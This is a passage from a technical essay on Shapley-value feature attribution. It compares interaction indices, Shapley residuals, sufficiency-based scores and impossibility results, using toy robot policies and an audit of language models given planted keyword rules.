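Whether the equal shares mislead a reader depends on which change to the inputs the reader has in mind. The features matter equally in that doubling any of the three readings doubles the output, and setting any of them to its average makes the output zero. But adding 0.1 to the reading of 10 raises the output only to 1.01, while adding 0.1 to the reading of 0.2 raises it to 1.5.

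The result also depends on the averages being zero. If two independent features each average 1 and have readings of 10 and 0.1, their product is 1, which is also its average. Their shares are then 4.95 and −4.95.

### A number for each pair

The obvious remedy is to report how much the effect of one sensor depends on the other. The pairwise interaction is what *a* adds when *b* is present minus what *a* adds when *b* is absent:

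$$v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})+v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction equals 0.8 for the AND robot, −0.8 for the OR robot and 0 for the additive robot. With only two features, it recovers everything lost in averaging, because subtracting half the interaction from a sensor's Shapley value gives what that sensor adds on its own, and adding half gives what it adds when the other sensor is already present.

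With more features, the interaction between *i* and *j* can change with the coalition *S* that is already present. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages over these coalitions:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr).$$

The weights are the same as if *i* and *j* were a single player and all players arrived in a random order. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses the usual interpretation, in which a positive index indicates synergy and a negative one indicates redundancy.

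Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that the individual Shapley values already add up to the whole difference, so the interaction indices are not further shares of the decision. For the AND robot, the two Shapley values and the interaction index add up to 1.6, twice the change in probability. For the OR robot, they add up to 0.

*n*-Shapley values correct the total. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), they include interactions among up to *n* features and satisfy an extended efficiency axiom. When the largest groups are pairs, the correction subtracts half of each interaction from both features involved:

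| Robot | *a* | *b* | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| OR | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Additive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

A negative interaction can still have more than one explanation. Suppose we fill in absent sensors from data in which each sensor is on half the time, independently of the other. In the OR robot with both sensors on, *b* makes *a* unnecessary. In the AND robot with *a* on and *b* off, *b* prevents *a* from having any effect. In both cases, *a* has a share of 0.1 and the interaction is −0.2. Only *b*'s share differs: it is 0.1 in the OR robot and −0.3 in the AND robot.

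*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) proposes labels that separate these cases. The method compares what a feature does alone, what it does when all the others are present, and what the others do without it. Of our first three robots, *a* would be "amplified" in the AND robot, "redundant" in the OR robot and "standalone" in the additive one. In an AND robot whose other sensor is off, *a* would be "gated".

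On functions with known logic, interaction values alone never distinguished redundant features from gated ones, while Oh's labels did so correctly about three quarters of the time. Labels calculated from Shapley interaction values together with the other features' attributions did about as well overall as Oh's estimates. A full set of Shapley attributions and interaction values can therefore contain the information needed to make this distinction, even though no single value does.

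In models trained on real data, Oh also looked at pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values. In between 45% and 57% of these pairs, the two features had different labels. Some of the differences may be slight, because the labels depend on cut-offs, but the ambiguity appears to be common outside invented examples.

### More than two features

Suppose a robot has three sensors, each independently on half the time, and stops exactly when an odd number are on. All three are now on. Knowing one or two readings leaves the chance of stopping at 1/2, while knowing all three raises it to 1. Each sensor has a Shapley value of 1/6, even though the robot's response depends entirely on the combination.

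Two methods that try to divide the total among features and groups of features treat this case differently. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each smaller group only what it adds when nothing else is present, and assigns the rest to the largest groups allowed. Faith-Shap instead adds terms for groups to the regression behind Kernel SHAP. With groups of up to ℓ features, it minimises

$$\sum_S\pi(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le \ell}E_T\Bigr)^2,$$

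with the fit forced to be exact for the empty and full coalitions. The terms other than $E_\emptyset$ therefore add up to *v*(*F*) − *v*(∅). Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices defined by a regression of this kind, only Faith-Shap satisfies the interaction versions of linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency.

For the three-sensor robot, the methods give these values:

| Method | Each sensor | Each pair | All three | Sum |
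|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/6 | none | none | 1/2 |
| Shapley interaction index, up to pairs | 1/6 | 1/4 | none | 5/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 1/6 | none | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1/12 | 1/4 | none | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap, up to triples | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Anyone who stops at pairs will see pairwise interactions in a policy that has only a three-way one.

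Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use the same function to argue that pair scores must either miss a three-way effect or spread it over the pairs. They report pair terms of zero for Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap. Those zeros are correct only if the calculation allows three-way terms, and the three-way term then contains the whole effect. They acknowledge that their theorem covers only this function and does not rule out pair scores in general.

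Their alternative records a feature's gain on its own and its smallest and largest gains in any coalition. The smallest gain is the feature's "uniqueness", the solo gain minus the smallest is its "redundancy", and the largest gain minus the solo gain is its "synergy". They measure gains as reductions in prediction error. If we instead measure gains in the probability of stopping, *a* has a synergy of 0.8 in the AND robot, a redundancy of 0.8 in the OR robot and a uniqueness of 0.4 in the additive robot. Its other scores are all zero.

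This distinguishes all three robots with only three numbers per feature. But those numbers add up to the feature's largest gain, not to a share of the decision, and finding the extremes exactly requires evaluating every coalition. A single strange coalition, perhaps a combination of readings that never occurs, can also determine an extreme.

Interaction indices can hide opposing effects too, because most of them are averages. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the group's total, but each pair reduces it by 0.1 because its members may not cooperate. The interaction between any two people is 1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 in every larger group. The Shapley interaction index averages these to exactly 0. Shapley–Taylor gives 0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091.

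Tsai and colleagues prefer the Faith-Shap result because it matches the loss from cooperation in nearly every coalition. But Faith-Shap also gives each person an individual value of 0.95, even though someone working alone achieves nothing. An index that fits most coalitions well can therefore fail to show that at least two people must take part.

A policy with 20 features has 190 pair terms and 1,140 triple terms, and over a million terms if we allow groups of every size. Exact values generally require evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions, as for ordinary Shapley values, but sampling can estimate them with fewer evaluations. Tsai and colleagues estimated pair terms for film reviews of 15 words and for bank-marketing records with 17 features. To reach the same accuracy, Faith-Shap needed about 890 model evaluations in both cases, the Shapley–Taylor index about 2,800 for the reviews and 7,400 for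 the bank records, and the Shapley interaction index about 4,000 and 10,400. *TT-FSI* (2026) introduces an algorithm intended to make Faith-Shap practical for more features. Even with faster calculation, an engineer still has 210 numbers to read for 20 features and their pairs.

Selecting only the largest terms makes the list manageable. When Tsai and colleagues explained a language model that classified film reviews, the strongest interaction in one positive review was between "Never" and "forgot". Each word alone counted against a positive rating, but their interaction counted 0.818 towards one.

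### How far a game is from additive

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, take a different approach and attach a warning to each Shapley value. Think of the coalitions as points, with a line joining any two that differ by one feature. For feature *i*, write its marginal contribution on every line where *i* joins, and 0 on every other line. Call this list $\nabla_i v$. Then look for a game $v_i$ whose changes along all the lines, $\nabla v_i$, come as close as possible to the list by least squares. Whatever remains is the residual:

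$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i.$$

The Shapley value of *i* is the change in $v_i$ from the empty to the full coalition. Every feature's residual is zero exactly when the game is additive, meaning each feature adds the same amount to every coalition it joins.

For *a* in the AND robot, the closest game changes from its empty value by 0.2 for *a* alone, −0.2 for *b* alone and 0.4 for both. This leaves an error of 0.2 or −0.2 on each of the four lines, so the residual has a length of 0.4. The OR robot's residual has the same length but opposite signs, and the additive robot's residual is zero. A nonzero length therefore shows that *a*'s share depends on *b*, but it does not distinguish AND from OR. The residuals of all the features sum to zero, so they add nothing to the total being explained.

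Residuals can also help locate an interaction. Kumar and colleagues compare $x_1+x_2+x_3$ with $x_1+2x_2x_3$ when every feature equals 1 and the features are independent with mean zero. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both functions. In the second function, the residual is zero for $x_1$ but nonzero for $x_2$ and for $x_3$. The residual for $x_2$ and $x_3$ taken together is also zero, which shows that these two features interact only with each other.

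In one of their examples, the Shapley values completely hide discrimination. An admissions rule scores applicants as *g* + *d* − 2*gd* and admits those who score above zero. Gender *g* is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and *d* is −1 or 1 for the two departments. An applicant with *g* = 1 and *d* = 1 scores 0 and is rejected, whereas a man applying to the same department would score 2. If both features average zero and are independent, each has a Shapley value of 0 for the first applicant. Adding gender before department raises the expected score by 1, and adding it after department lowers the score by 1, so its average contribution is 0.

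Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a trained decision tree that estimates whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. Its average estimate was 0.24. Adding the light level, 320, raised the estimate to 0.40 when the hour was unknown, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01 when the hour was known to be 10. The share for light was the average of these two changes, 0.16 and −0.24, which is −0.04. The residual shows that light's effect depended on the hour, whereas the small share alone would suggest that light hardly mattered.

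A residual can also come from the data instead of the model. For the linear model $x_1+3x_2$, the marginal characteristic function gives no residual. But if the two features are standardised, have a correlation of 0.5 and both equal 1, the conditional function gives each feature a residual of length 1. This residual arises because each feature's value gives information about the other's, even though the model has no interaction. Pairwise interactions can also come from the data, since they too describe the characteristic function.

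Residuals take a lot of computation because they require the value of every coalition, and each residual has an entry for every line between coalitions. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features. They had not yet tested whether residuals help people make better decisions about models.

### Testing the methods on planted rules

One audit, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested whether Shapley methods could recover AND and OR rules from working systems. It covers typed decision models, which are language models that read a text and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing anything. Such a model fits the definition of a policy, with the words of the text as its features. The audit deleted absent words from the text and ran Kernel SHAP on the chosen answer's probability and log-odds.

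Both versions satisfy efficiency, each on its own scale (with probabilities limited to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 to keep the log-odds finite). The attributions therefore sum to the exact total, but the additive approximation still fit poorly. On yes-or-no questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it explained a median of only 3% of the weighted variation in probability across coalitions. The median for log-odds was 33%, although the two figures are not directly comparable because they describe different quantities.

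The audit first compared the versions on 100 texts without planted rules, 60 of them from the sentence task and 40 invented emergency-room notes. The deletion test removes words one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the probability of the original answer along the way. A lower score is better because removing important words should reduce that probability. The insertion test adds words in the same order, and a higher score is better. For the smallest of the Tev1 models, the results were:

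| Task | Deletion, probability | Deletion, log-odds | Insertion, probability | Insertion, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, three answers | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.774 | 0.740 |
| Sentences, yes or no | 0.359 | 0.455 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Emergency notes, three answers | 0.122 | 0.130 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.211 | 0.180 | 0.932 | 0.956 |

Log-odds gave clearly better results only on the yes-or-no questions about emergency notes. On a related deletion measure, across six models, the version calculated on the scale used for scoring did slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both versions did better than ranking words by the effect of deleting each one alone.

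Each planted rule was an instruction in the question to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "saffron". Some rules required any one of two or three words (OR), and others required both of two words (AND). The audit covered only cases in which the model followed the rule. Both Shapley versions ranked the code words at the top with 96% to 99% precision for both kinds of rule. Deleting one word at a time reached only 64% precision for the two-word OR rule, because the other word still triggered it. This is an advantage of averaging over coalitions, but a reader could not tell from the shares alone which kind of rule the model had followed.

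The audit therefore calculated the Shapley interaction index for the five highest-ranked words in each case. The index depends on whether the output is measured in probability or log-odds. Suppose two words each multiply the odds of an answer by nine, starting from even odds. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with one word and to 0.988 with both. The words look redundant in probability, where the interaction is −0.31, but independent in log-odds, where it is zero.

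The following table gives the percentage of cases in which each version recovered the rule, pooled over six models:

| Planted rule | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words (OR) | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three words (OR) | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two words (AND) | 100% | 91.1% |

Log-odds did better than probability on the OR rules, by about 10 and 14 percentage points, and worse on the AND rule, by about 9. According to the audit, probability did worse on the OR rules because its values were so close to 1 that the code words' interaction was hard to separate from those of other words. Under an AND rule, the probability is often close to 0 until both words are present, and log-odds magnify tiny changes near 0.

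These percentages come from about 80 evaluations per rule, based on only 9 to 24 different notes. The advantage of log-odds on OR rules also disappeared for an ordinary language model that answered with a single token. An engineer who doesn't know the rule in advance can begin with the simple pairwise interaction, which needs only four evaluations. Its sign was right in 98% to 100% of cases on both scales when it was computed for the correct pair of code words.

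The audit also tested whether the signs of the interactions helped other language models predict the smallest Tev1 model's decisions. Four models made predictions on 55 altered notes without seeing the rule. Given only the log-odds shares, the largest of the four, Gemma4-31B, was right 80% of the time and wrong on all ten notes that contained just one of the two words an AND rule required. When it also received the interaction signs, its accuracy rose to 98% and it got all ten right. Nimble-9B improved from 80% to 96%, but the other two models hardly changed.

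## Do the values show which inputs were sufficient for the action?

An engineer investigating a stop may care more about which sensor readings were enough to make the robot stop than about how the sensors interact. Suppose a policy always takes its most probable action. A set of features is sufficient for that action if the policy takes it whenever those features keep their observed values, regardless of the other features' values. The set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Researchers who explain models with formal logic call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) interprets each abductive explanation as a rule, such as "if sensor *a* is on, stop".

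A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose readings we could change to get a different action. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to secure the action or to change it.

### An irrelevant sensor with a share

Suppose a robot stops if sensor *a* or sensor *b* is on, and each is on half the time, independently of the other. Now *a* is on, *b* is off, and the robot stops. The only minimal sufficient set is {*a*}, so *b* is irrelevant. Averaging over the absent sensors gives these values:

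| Readings present | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| neither | 3/4 |
| *a* is on | 1 |
| *b* is off | 1/2 |
| both | 1 |

Sensor *a* adds 1/4 if it joins first and 1/2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3/8. Sensor *b* subtracts 1/4 if it joins first and changes nothing if it joins second, so its value is −1/8. The two values add up to 1/4, as efficiency requires, but sensor *b* has a nonzero value even though it is irrelevant. Correlation cannot explain this, because the sensors are independent, so the marginal and conditional characteristic functions agree.

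Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found several mismatches of this kind. One of their functions has three yes-or-no inputs:

$$(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(\neg x_1\wedge x_3).$$

We can think of it as a robot that obeys its front sensor ($x_2$) when moving forward ($x_1=1$) and its rear sensor ($x_3$) when reversing. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, two states in which the robot is moving forward have these shares of the decision to stop:

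| Sensors | Action | Minimal sufficient sets | Direction | Front | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| front off, rear on | drive on | {direction, front} | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| both on | stop | {direction, front}, {front, rear} | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

In the first state, the rear sensor has a share of 1/8 even though it is irrelevant. In the second, the direction is relevant, but its share is zero because two effects cancel, as the effects of gender did in the admissions rule. If we know only that the front sensor is on, learning that the robot is moving forward raises the probability of stopping from 3/4 to 1. If we know only that the rear sensor is on, the same information lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2.

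A fixed baseline does not solve the problem. If the baseline is a reversing robot with both sensors off, the rear sensor gets 1/2 in the first state, even though it is irrelevant there, and the direction gets −1/2.

### How common the mismatches are

Huang and Marques-Silva went through all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no inputs, calculating exact Shapley values in each of the 16 possible states. They counted the functions with at least one mismatch:

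| Mismatch | Functions affected |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero share | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a share of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero share while a relevant one has zero | 3.96% |

These percentages overstate how often the problem affects a single decision, because a function is counted if even one of its 16 states has the problem. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 states, or about 10%. A relevant feature had a share of zero in at most 4% of states.

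Most of these functions look nothing like a trained policy, so Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. Irrelevant features outranked relevant ones in about 31% of the 3,200 possible states. The rate ranged from 3% to 59% across the datasets. No relevant feature had a share of exactly zero. Ranking errors were more common in these trained models than in the full set of four-input functions, but six small trees are weak evidence about neural policies.

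In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. The forward-and-reverse robot illustrates one of their constructions, which takes two copies of any function, gives each its own inputs, and adds a switch that chooses between them. When the copies have matching inputs and both output 1, the switch is relevant but has a share of zero.

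The proofs give little information about how often an irrelevant feature has a nonzero share. For four features, they guarantee about 250 functions where this happens, but the exhaustive count was 65,320. As the number of features grows, the guaranteed fraction of all functions approaches zero.

In another of their examples, an irrelevant input ranks highest by absolute Shapley value. The policy acts only if exactly two of its first three inputs are on and the fourth is also on. When all four are on, the policy does not act, and the first three inputs are enough to guarantee this whatever the fourth is. But the fourth input has a Shapley value of 0.17 for the decision to act, while each of the first three has −0.12.

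### A different question

A good reply to these examples is that Shapley values and sufficient sets answer different questions. In the first robot, *b*'s −1/8 correctly reflects that an "off" reading lowers the probability of stopping from 3/4 to 1/2 when we do not yet know *a*. The Shapley value averages such changes over the orders in which we could learn the readings, whereas a sufficient set identifies readings that guarantee the action. A feature can therefore affect the average without being needed to guarantee the action.

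Huang and Marques-Silva rank features by the absolute size of their Shapley values, which hides whether a feature favours or opposes the action the policy took. In the last example, the fourth input made acting more likely, but the policy did not act. An engineer who kept the sign would see that this input counted against the decision.

But an irrelevant feature's share can also favour the action taken. One function from *A Refutation* simplifies to a rule that a robot brakes only if it is moving and at least one of its two sensors is on. Suppose the robot is standing still, with its front sensor off and its rear sensor on. Standing still is enough to prevent braking whatever the sensors read, yet the front sensor has a share of −1/24 in the decision to brake, which gives it some credit for the robot not braking.

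*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, considers the objection that Shapley values and relevance might measure different things. They answer that they cannot see any meaning for the values that would not mislead people, since an essential feature can receive zero. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's assurance that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero.

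The values have a clear meaning, as the account of *b*'s −1/8 shows. The confusion comes from the quoted assurance, which paraphrases the dummy axiom. That axiom concerns a feature's influence on the characteristic function, and *b* does influence that function. But a reader would naturally take "no influence on the prediction" to cover a sensor whose reading could not have changed the stop. Huang and Marques-Silva are right that Shapley values do not satisfy this stronger reading, and that a share of zero cannot establish that a feature was unimportant.

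A weaker defence of SHAP is that it is widely used and has supported discoveries published in leading journals. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote researchers who make this defence while acknowledging the method's limitations. The paper argues that popularity cannot establish rigour and calls for the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP to be reassessed. The examples justify reassessing studies that treated a high share as proof that an input was needed for a prediction. They do not undermine studies that used the shares only to describe changes in a model's average output.

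### Changing the game

The titles of the 2023 papers blame Shapley values themselves. The group's later work blames the game to which researchers apply them. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), the flaws "result solely from the choice of characteristic function". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep Shapley's rule and replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

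$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }S\text{ is sufficient for the action},\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the first robot, *a* now gets 1 and *b* gets 0. When the forward-moving robot drives on, the direction and the front sensor get 1/2 each and the rear sensor gets 0. When it stops with both sensors on, the front sensor gets 2/3 and the direction and the rear sensor get 1/6 each, so the direction's share is no longer 0.

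Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's repaired score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so marginal contributions are never negative and cannot cancel each other out. A feature in a minimal sufficient set contributes 1 when it joins the rest of that set. Conversely, if adding a feature makes an insufficient set sufficient, the enlarged set must contain a minimal sufficient set that includes the feature.

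All of Shapley's axioms still hold, so the dispute is mainly about which game to use. The dummy axiom now gives irrelevant features a score of zero because they are exactly the dummies of the new game. Efficiency now makes the scores sum to 1 unless the policy takes the same action in every state, so the total no longer measures a change in the probability of the action. Renumbering the actions doesn't change the repaired scores, which avoids the problem of averaging action labels.

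Shapley's rule can produce misleading zeros partly because it averages contributions, which lets positive and negative ones cancel. Averaging causes this problem only in games that have both.

Létoffé and colleagues tried a milder repair, in which a coalition's value is the probability that the action stays the same when the absent features vary. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, the SHAP package ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 states, while the modified version never did. But when a policy can only stop or drive on, and the robot stops, the probability that the action stays the same is the probability that the robot stops, so the milder repair leaves *b*'s attribution at −1/8.

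### What the repair costs

A test of sufficiency requires a definition of "the same action", which is harder for continuous actions. Létoffé and colleagues use an example that we can treat as a policy choosing a velocity:

| First input | Second input | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1/2 |
| off | on | 3/2 |
| on | off | 1 |
| on | on | 1 |

When both inputs are on, the first alone fixes the velocity at 1, yet its ordinary Shapley value is 0 and the second input's is 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues call the second input irrelevant, but they also treat velocities that differ by no more than 0.5 as the same. At that tolerance, the second input is sufficient too, because it keeps the velocity at either 1 or 3/2. Each input's repaired score would then be 1/2. The intended scores of 1 and 0 require a smaller tolerance. Their 2026 overview requires equal outputs, which avoids this mistake,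 and adds a continuous function in which the first input again fixes the output but has a Shapley value of 0.

The values here also depend on whether impossible states are counted. In the earlier example, one sensor always copies another, and the policy reads only the original. If a sufficient set has to work for every combination of readings, the original gets 1 and the copy gets 0. If it has to work only in states the robot can visit, either reading is sufficient and each gets 1/2.

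Sufficiency is also strict, so a coalition that produces the action in all but one of a million states has the same value as one that makes no difference. This may suit an engineer who needs a guarantee, but one who wants to know what usually drives the policy would lose useful information.

Shapley-based scores that respect relevance can also be harder to compute. In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva argued that computing any such score exactly would probably be impractical for a class of logical circuits on which ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. Létoffé and colleagues later proved that their repaired scores are NP-hard to compute for this class, so no known algorithm computes them efficiently in every case.

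For complex models, the tool nuSHAP tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A coalition passes if no sampled input contradicts it, so it passes automatically if no sampled input shares its readings. Passing therefore guarantees sufficiency only within the sample, not for the policy as a whole.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for the iris flower data. They see essentially no correlation between the tools, which fits most of the datasets but not iris. The comparison shows that the two games give different rankings, but not which ranking an engineer should use.

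### Scores built from the sufficient sets

Other researchers score features directly from the list of minimal sufficient sets. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that approves applicants who are over 20 and want the money for education, or have a credit score above 700, or have more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets every condition has three minimal sufficient sets: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Showing only the first set would hide that the credit score was enough by itself.

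They propose three ways to combine the sets. The Holler–Packel index counts the sets that contain a feature. The Deegan–Packel index divides one point equally among the members of each set and adds up each feature's points. The Responsibility index considers only the smallest set containing the feature and gives the feature one divided by that set's size. The table below compares them with the repaired Shapley scores for the loan and for the forward-moving robot with both sensors on:

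| Score | Age, purpose, credit, balance | Direction, front, rear |
|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Repaired Shapley | 1/12, 1/12, 5/12, 5/12 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

All four scores give irrelevant features zero. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) connects them to measures of voting power, in which a sufficient set is like a winning coalition and a feature matters if the coalition would lose without it. The scores still differ in how much importance they give the relevant features. Holler–Packel rates the applicant's age and credit score equally, although age is sufficient only in combination with the purpose. Responsibility rates the front sensor the same as the other two inputs, although the robot cannot stop in this state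 without the front sensor.

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their indices is the only one satisfying its own list of axioms. The lists keep symmetry and the rule that irrelevant features score zero, but replace Shapley's versions of efficiency and monotonicity. Some of the new efficiency conditions justify their index better than others. Deegan–Packel scores must add up to the number of minimal sufficient sets, which makes sense if each set should count for one point. Holler–Packel scores must add up to the total number of times features appear in the sets, so accepting this condition already means accepting that we should count appearances.

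Giving up Shapley's fixed total makes it possible for scores to distinguish the AND robot from the OR robot when both sensors are on. The repaired scores, like the ordinary Shapley values, give every sensor 1/2 in both robots. But the AND robot has one minimal sufficient set, {*a*, *b*}, and the OR robot has two, {*a*} and {*b*}. The Deegan–Packel and Responsibility indices therefore give each sensor 1/2 in the AND robot and 1 in the OR robot, so the engineer can see that either sensor alone could have stopped the OR robot.

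## Do the values predict what the policy would do if an input changed?

A sufficient set guarantees an action as long as certain readings stay the same. Engineers also want to know what happens when a reading changes, such as whether a robot would have been less likely to brake if an obstacle had been slightly further away. People often use Shapley values to answer such questions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who reads a patient's SHAP values as a guide to what would happen if someone acted on the highlighted feature. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

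### A policy with one input

If a policy has only one input, there is only one order in which to add it, and efficiency alone determines its Shapley value:

$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the output for the current reading and *X* is a random reading from the baseline distribution. The value φ predicts how much the output would fall, on average, if we replaced the current reading with a random baseline reading. But the formula does not contain the slope of *f* at *x*, or the output at any particular nearby reading.

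Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives a person the score

$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2,$$

where *x* has a standard normal distribution in the population. The average of (*x* − 1)² is 2, so the average score is 0 and the Shapley value always equals the score:

| *x* | Score | Shapley value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

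Raising *x* from 1 to 2 would lower the score from 2, the highest possible, to 1. A person with *x* = 1 might expect the opposite, because their Shapley value is +2 and their *x* is above average. The Shapley values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 2 are equal, even though the slopes there are opposite.

The output can be sensitive to an input whose Shapley value is zero. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) consider the function cos(2π*x*₁) + sin(2π*x*₂), with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. At *x*₁ = 1/4, the first input's Shapley value is zero, but the function is at its steepest in that input. Enouen and Liu recommend looking at a feature's Shapley values over all inputs before calling it unimportant. Practitioners often average the absolute Shapley values over a dataset and discard the features with small averages, a practice that *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP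 values* (2025) examines. Here, the first input's average would be about 0.64, which shows that it matters somewhere but not which way it moves the output.

Linear models with independent features are an exception, because each share is the feature's coefficient times the gap between its reading and its average. Suppose the coefficient is −0.1 and the reading is 3 below average. The share is +0.3, even though raising the reading would lower the output. An engineer who knows the reading and its average can divide 0.3 by −3 to recover the coefficient and predict the effect of any change. This fails only when the reading equals its average, because the share is then zero whatever the coefficient is.

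### Two policies with the same share

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that no such calculation works for richer classes of models. Their result covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, or efficiency, with the average output as the reference. The second, linearity, concerns models without interactions. If the model is a sum of separate functions,

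$$f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d),$$

a linear method must give each feature the share it would get if its own function were the whole model. This is different from the additivity axiom, which applies to the sum of any two games, including games with interactions. For a model of this form, the two properties together fix every share:

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

Each feature therefore behaves like the input of a one-input policy, and an example with one input is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose a robot measures the distance to an obstacle on a scale from 0 to 10. All distances are equally likely in the baseline, and the current reading is 5. Two policies have these probabilities of braking, with straight lines between the values at 4, 5 and 6:

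| Distance | Rising policy | Falling policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| below 4 or above 6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both policies currently brake with probability 0.6 and have an average braking probability of 0.4, so the distance has a share of 0.2 in each. If the distance increases slightly, the rising policy becomes more likely to brake and the falling policy less likely. Someone who knew only the share and the current probability could not tell which policy the robot has.

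We can give the policy almost any behaviour near 5 and keep the share the same by changing its behaviour elsewhere. For instance, if its probability averaged 0.8 between 4 and 6, it would have to average 0.3 at the other distances. With several inputs, we can do this separately for each feature's function, so two models can have the same share for every feature and still respond differently to every input.

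This construction works only if the engineer's question concerns just a region around the current input and the baseline includes readings outside that region. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine different behaviours inside the region with the outside behaviour needed to restore the shares. Linear models are not rich enough, because their slope near 5 determines their slope everywhere. Neural networks easily are, according to Bilodeau and colleagues.

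### No better than a coin

Suppose the engineer uses a rule to turn the shares into a yes-or-no answer to the question "Would a greater distance make braking more likely?" The rule's sensitivity is how often it gives "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and its specificity is how often it gives "no" when the correct answer is no. Both are worst-case rates, meaning the lowest for any model in the class.

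We could also ignore the shares and toss a biased coin that gives "yes" with probability *p*. Its sensitivity is *p* and its specificity is 1 − *p*, so they add up to 1. A useful rule needs a sum above 1, and a perfect rule has a sum of 2.

The rising and falling policies have the same share, so any rule based on the shares must answer "yes" with the same probability *p* for both. Its sensitivity can be at most *p*, because of the rising policy, and its specificity at most 1 − *p*, because of the falling one. Therefore

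$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

A rule that is always right about the rising policy must always be wrong about the falling one, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by failing to improve on random guessing. More computing time would not help, because the shares in the example are already exact.

### Which methods the theorem covers

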